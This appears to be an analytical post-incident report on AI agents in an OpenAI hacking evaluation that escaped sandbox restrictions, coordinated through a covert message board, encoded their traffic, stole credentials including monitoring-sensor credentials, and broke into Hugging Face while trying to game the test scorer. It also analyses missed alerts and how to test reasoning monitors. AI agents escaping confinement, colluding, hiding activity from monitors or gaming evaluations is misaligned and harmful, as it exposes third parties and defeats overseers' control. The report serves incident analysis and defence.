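The alert of 27 June was one of several warnings that OpenAI received before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it did not intend to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test machines had no direct internet access, but agents got around this restriction by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package store, and shared their discoveries on a message board that they had built inside it. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took more credentials and downloaded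 four private code repositories. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this, and they were trying to get a passing score on the test.

### What each team saw

In the table below, "not recorded" means that no safety layer produced a signal. "Not joined" means that layers or teams had signals that nobody connected in time. "Not escalated" means that people understood a signal, but nobody with authority acted on it. The events come from OpenAI's report, except for Hugging Face's own detection. OpenAI has not explained most of the failures, so many of these labels are inferences.

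| Date | Who saw what | What they did | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response | Not escalated (inferred) |
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open services on a network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue | Not escalated |
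| 4–5 July | The package store crashed under the agents' traffic; an alert led responders to an unauthorised account and other changes | They took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | Not joined to the earlier findings (inferred) |
| 7 July | OpenAI knew that agents had compromised the store | It resumed its hacking evaluations | Not joined to the earlier findings (inferred) |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert while agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Nothing | Not recorded (inferred) |
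| 11–13 July | Several of Hugging Face's layers produced signals | Its security team cut off the intruders on 13 July | Not joined in time |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI learned of it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Not joined (inferred) |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls from accounts linked to the package store | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later | None, though the response was slow |
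| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files; Hugging Face had already replaced two of them | The companies connected their investigations | None |

### Six weeks of warnings

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders found that agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, its incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Either nobody told them about the earlier finding, or whoever did failed to convey its importance.

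OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. Scanning a network is ordinary behaviour in a hacking test, so they may have treated the alert as resolved once they had found a familiar cause.

Checking the store's records might have changed their minds. On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the store and created two administrator accounts. Anyone who checked the list of administrators the next day would probably have noticed accounts that no employee had set up. Responders did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July, after the crash.

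Their response was reasonable for a compromised server. That day they preserved its storage, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and blocked the routes the agents had used, and the next day they reported the flaw to the software's developer. These steps repaired the store but did not address the agents' tendency to attack it. On 6 July, before the hacking evaluations resumed, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI later included these attempts in its list of key events, so a record of them existed, but it did not say there who made them.

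Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the evaluations resuming. By that afternoon they had used a different method to start a new message board. OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board and its route to the internet were available, so rebuilding the store removed the board but not anything the model had learned from using it.

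If the people who resumed the evaluations had compared the findings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, they would have seen agents repeatedly misusing shared infrastructure and cooperating to do so. The last two findings concerned the same store and the same evaluation, so connecting them required no new detector. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI might have resumed the tests anyway.

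The gap from 8 to 13 July is harder to classify. OpenAI had stored the agents' reasoning, but its reasoning monitor focused on coding work and did not raise an alarm about these runs. The table counts this as "not recorded" because, although the raw text existed, no layer produced a signal to combine with others. The agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour on the new board, mostly by creating folders on a software distribution server. A simple count of new folders per hour might have revealed this without analysing their contents, unless normal use of the server created folders at a similar rate.

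### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim of the attack. It had not yet received the alert that prompted its own investigation. Hugging Face's public announcement contained no server names, account names or credentials that OpenAI could search for in its own logs, and Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

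That alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 14:43, agents stole more tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59, they had full control of an underlying server. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Under OpenAI's new response targets, staff should pause a run within about an hour of a severe, unexplained alert from the company's reasoning monitor.

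On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left in an account on an outside storage service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package-store server and the same storage account. A shared credential could have been a coincidence, since the first credentials the agents used were publicly exposed, but the matching server name and storage account made that very unlikely.

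It is unclear whether Hugging Face already had those identifiers on 17 July. If it did, a private exchange of server and account names could have connected the cases three days earlier and perhaps prevented the attack of 19 July. Publishing such details can reveal to an active attacker what the investigators know, but sharing them confidentially with other companies avoids most of that risk.

### Detection at Hugging Face

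Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security telemetry, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that "it was the correlation of those signals that flagged the compromise". The company published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A third-party summary of that account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, reports that several layers produced signals during the attack, including the system that collects security logs in one place, but that the alerts did not receive a high enough priority and nobody combined them while the attack was under way.

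These accounts are compatible if Hugging Face combined the signals late, and the dates support that reading. OpenAI's timeline shows agents first extracting secrets from a production worker at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face said in its announcement on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests it did so on the Monday.

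OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, or groups of servers, in under 13 hours. A detector that works in daily batches, like Salesforce's, might have reported the intrusion only after the agents had gained this access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This implies that its paging was slower or less reliable on the weekend of the attack.

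Combining signals helped Hugging Face end the intrusion but did not prevent serious damage. By then, the agents had accessed five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests. The initial disclosure gives no false-positive rate or daily alert count, so it shows that combining signals can expose an attack but not how reliably. Hugging Face detected the attack about a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, although only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning on file.

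### Reconstruction from the logs

According to its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions from between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. About 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. The clusters averaged only 2.8 actions each, so there were still too many for people to read quickly. At five minutes per cluster, one analyst would need over 500 hours.

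Hugging Face therefore used language models to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are publicly available, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

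The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so complete logs were not enough to understand the attack. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. An operator who checks only whether records exist would overestimate how much of their content a detector can read. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face lists "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that AI attackers increase.

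The total of 17,613 actions is also a poor measure of how many chances Hugging Face had to detect the attack. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* explains that the reconstruction combined the company's logs with agent logs recovered from a third party's machine, which the agents had used as a base. According to the daily counts in noze's summary, 4,914 actions, or 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July, before agents entered the production systems, so Hugging Face's internal sensors could not have detected most of them.

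Some outside evidence supports the reconstruction. The threat-intelligence firm behind the SC Media article found two public repositories that the agents had used to store files. It listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads are consistent with Hugging Face's account of how the agents expanded their access, but they cover less than nine of the campaign's about 108 hours, so they cannot confirm the rest of the timeline.

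The two companies' timelines also differ in places. According to noze's summary, agents ran commands with full administrator rights on the third party's machine from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. Each company worked from partial records, and "first confirmed" may only mean the earliest case OpenAI could prove. The difference does not affect the overall story, but it could mislead someone trying to match an alert to the action that caused it.

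### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, had access to the agents' side of the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Only a small minority of the agents in these experiments used the board, but of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

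The runs were therefore far from independent. A monitor that scored each run separately could have produced hundreds of alerts without showing that they belonged to one operation. Matching the runs by the board they all used would have shown the connection, even though each agent had its own task and sandbox.

The number of agents was much less obvious from outside. Hugging Face initially described an autonomous agent framework that used an unknown model and worked through many short-lived sandboxes. The company could see the attackers' actions but not which agent had decided on each one.

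Wijk and colleagues agree with Hugging Face that the agents were trying to cheat, but found that the agents seemed more interested in how the automated scorer worked than in the answers. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution, so an answer key would not have helped them. Hugging Face, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), inferred instead that the agent broke in because it thought the company might host the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online.

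Hugging Face could not easily have learned this from its logs, because agents with either motive might have opened the same datasets. Telling the motives apart required the agents' messages and written reasoning. The difference matters for prevention because moving the answer keys elsewhere would not remove the incentive to investigate the scorer, whereas removing impossible tasks might.

OpenAI's data supports that idea. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI had compiled a list of unsolved tasks beforehand, it would have had an easy way to choose which runs to examine first.

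The investigation was unusually open but had important limits. OpenAI gave the investigators the transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and an export of the board with about 1.2 million entries. It planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to examine data missing from their earlier drafts. They substantially revised the report after each return visit, which is a good reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from the first logs a company provides.

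OpenAI also chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. They could not run the main model themselves. They also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July.

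Almost all the transcripts they examined dated from 7 July or later, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. Their findings therefore provide independent evidence about the week of the attack, but information about how OpenAI responded to the warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July comes from OpenAI's own account.

### Would OpenAI's current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The investigators did not check this, because the effectiveness of safeguards was also outside their remit.

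The claim is plausible. If we count from the first theft of secrets, at 04:38 on 11 July, a page "more than a day" earlier would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for two days, had run the new message board for a day and a half, and had taken control of the virtual machine around a sandbox. They often described what they were doing in plain language, so only a very poor monitor reading it would have flagged nothing.

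That also makes the incident an easy test. The monitor needed to flag only one of many misbehaving runs. If it catches a share *r* of such runs and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ:

| Share of misbehaving runs caught | One agent | 50 agents | 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
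| 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. Even a monitor that missed 95% of misbehaving runs would probably have flagged at least one of them. The chance would be lower if the monitor tended to miss something that all the agents did, because its misses would then coincide. Flagging one agent among more than 50 is also weak evidence that the monitor would catch an agent working alone.

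OpenAI gives no method, alarm level or false-positive rate for the claim. It also doesn't say whether lessons from the incident went into the monitor. If they did, the monitor may have learned to recognise this particular incident. Even if they didn't, one success in one incident is compatible with a detection rate as low as 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier.

OpenAI makes two similar claims about the safeguards in its products. The first is that, in preliminary tests, the model that reviews Codex's riskier actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. This is more informative than a claim about a single page because it covers many separate actions, but it also lacks a false-positive rate. The second is that OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards would have flagged the high-risk responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is much less impressive because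 ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so a safeguard that flags hacking would flag an agent attacking only its assigned target as well as one attacking Hugging Face.

A fair test would fix the monitor's model, instructions and alarm levels before anyone chose the test cases. An outside team would then stage incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen. Some should involve one agent instead of hundreds, and some should involve agents that reveal little in their reasoning. The monitor would receive each run's events in order, with its normal processing delay, and testers would compare the time it first paged someone with the time of the first serious harm.

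The test also needs several weeks of ordinary research, including legitimate hacking evaluations. In an evaluation with 30,000 harmless runs, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would page someone 30 times. Whether staff would tolerate that depends on how long each alarm takes to resolve. Catching 20 out of 20 staged incidents would support a detection rate of at least 83%. Supporting a rate of at least 95% would take 72 out of 72, which would be expensive if each incident involved many agents.

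The test should include the people who receive the pages, and they should not know which incidents are staged. The alert of 27 June did not prevent the attack, even though it came 14 days before the break-in, much earlier than the warning the new monitor would supposedly have given.
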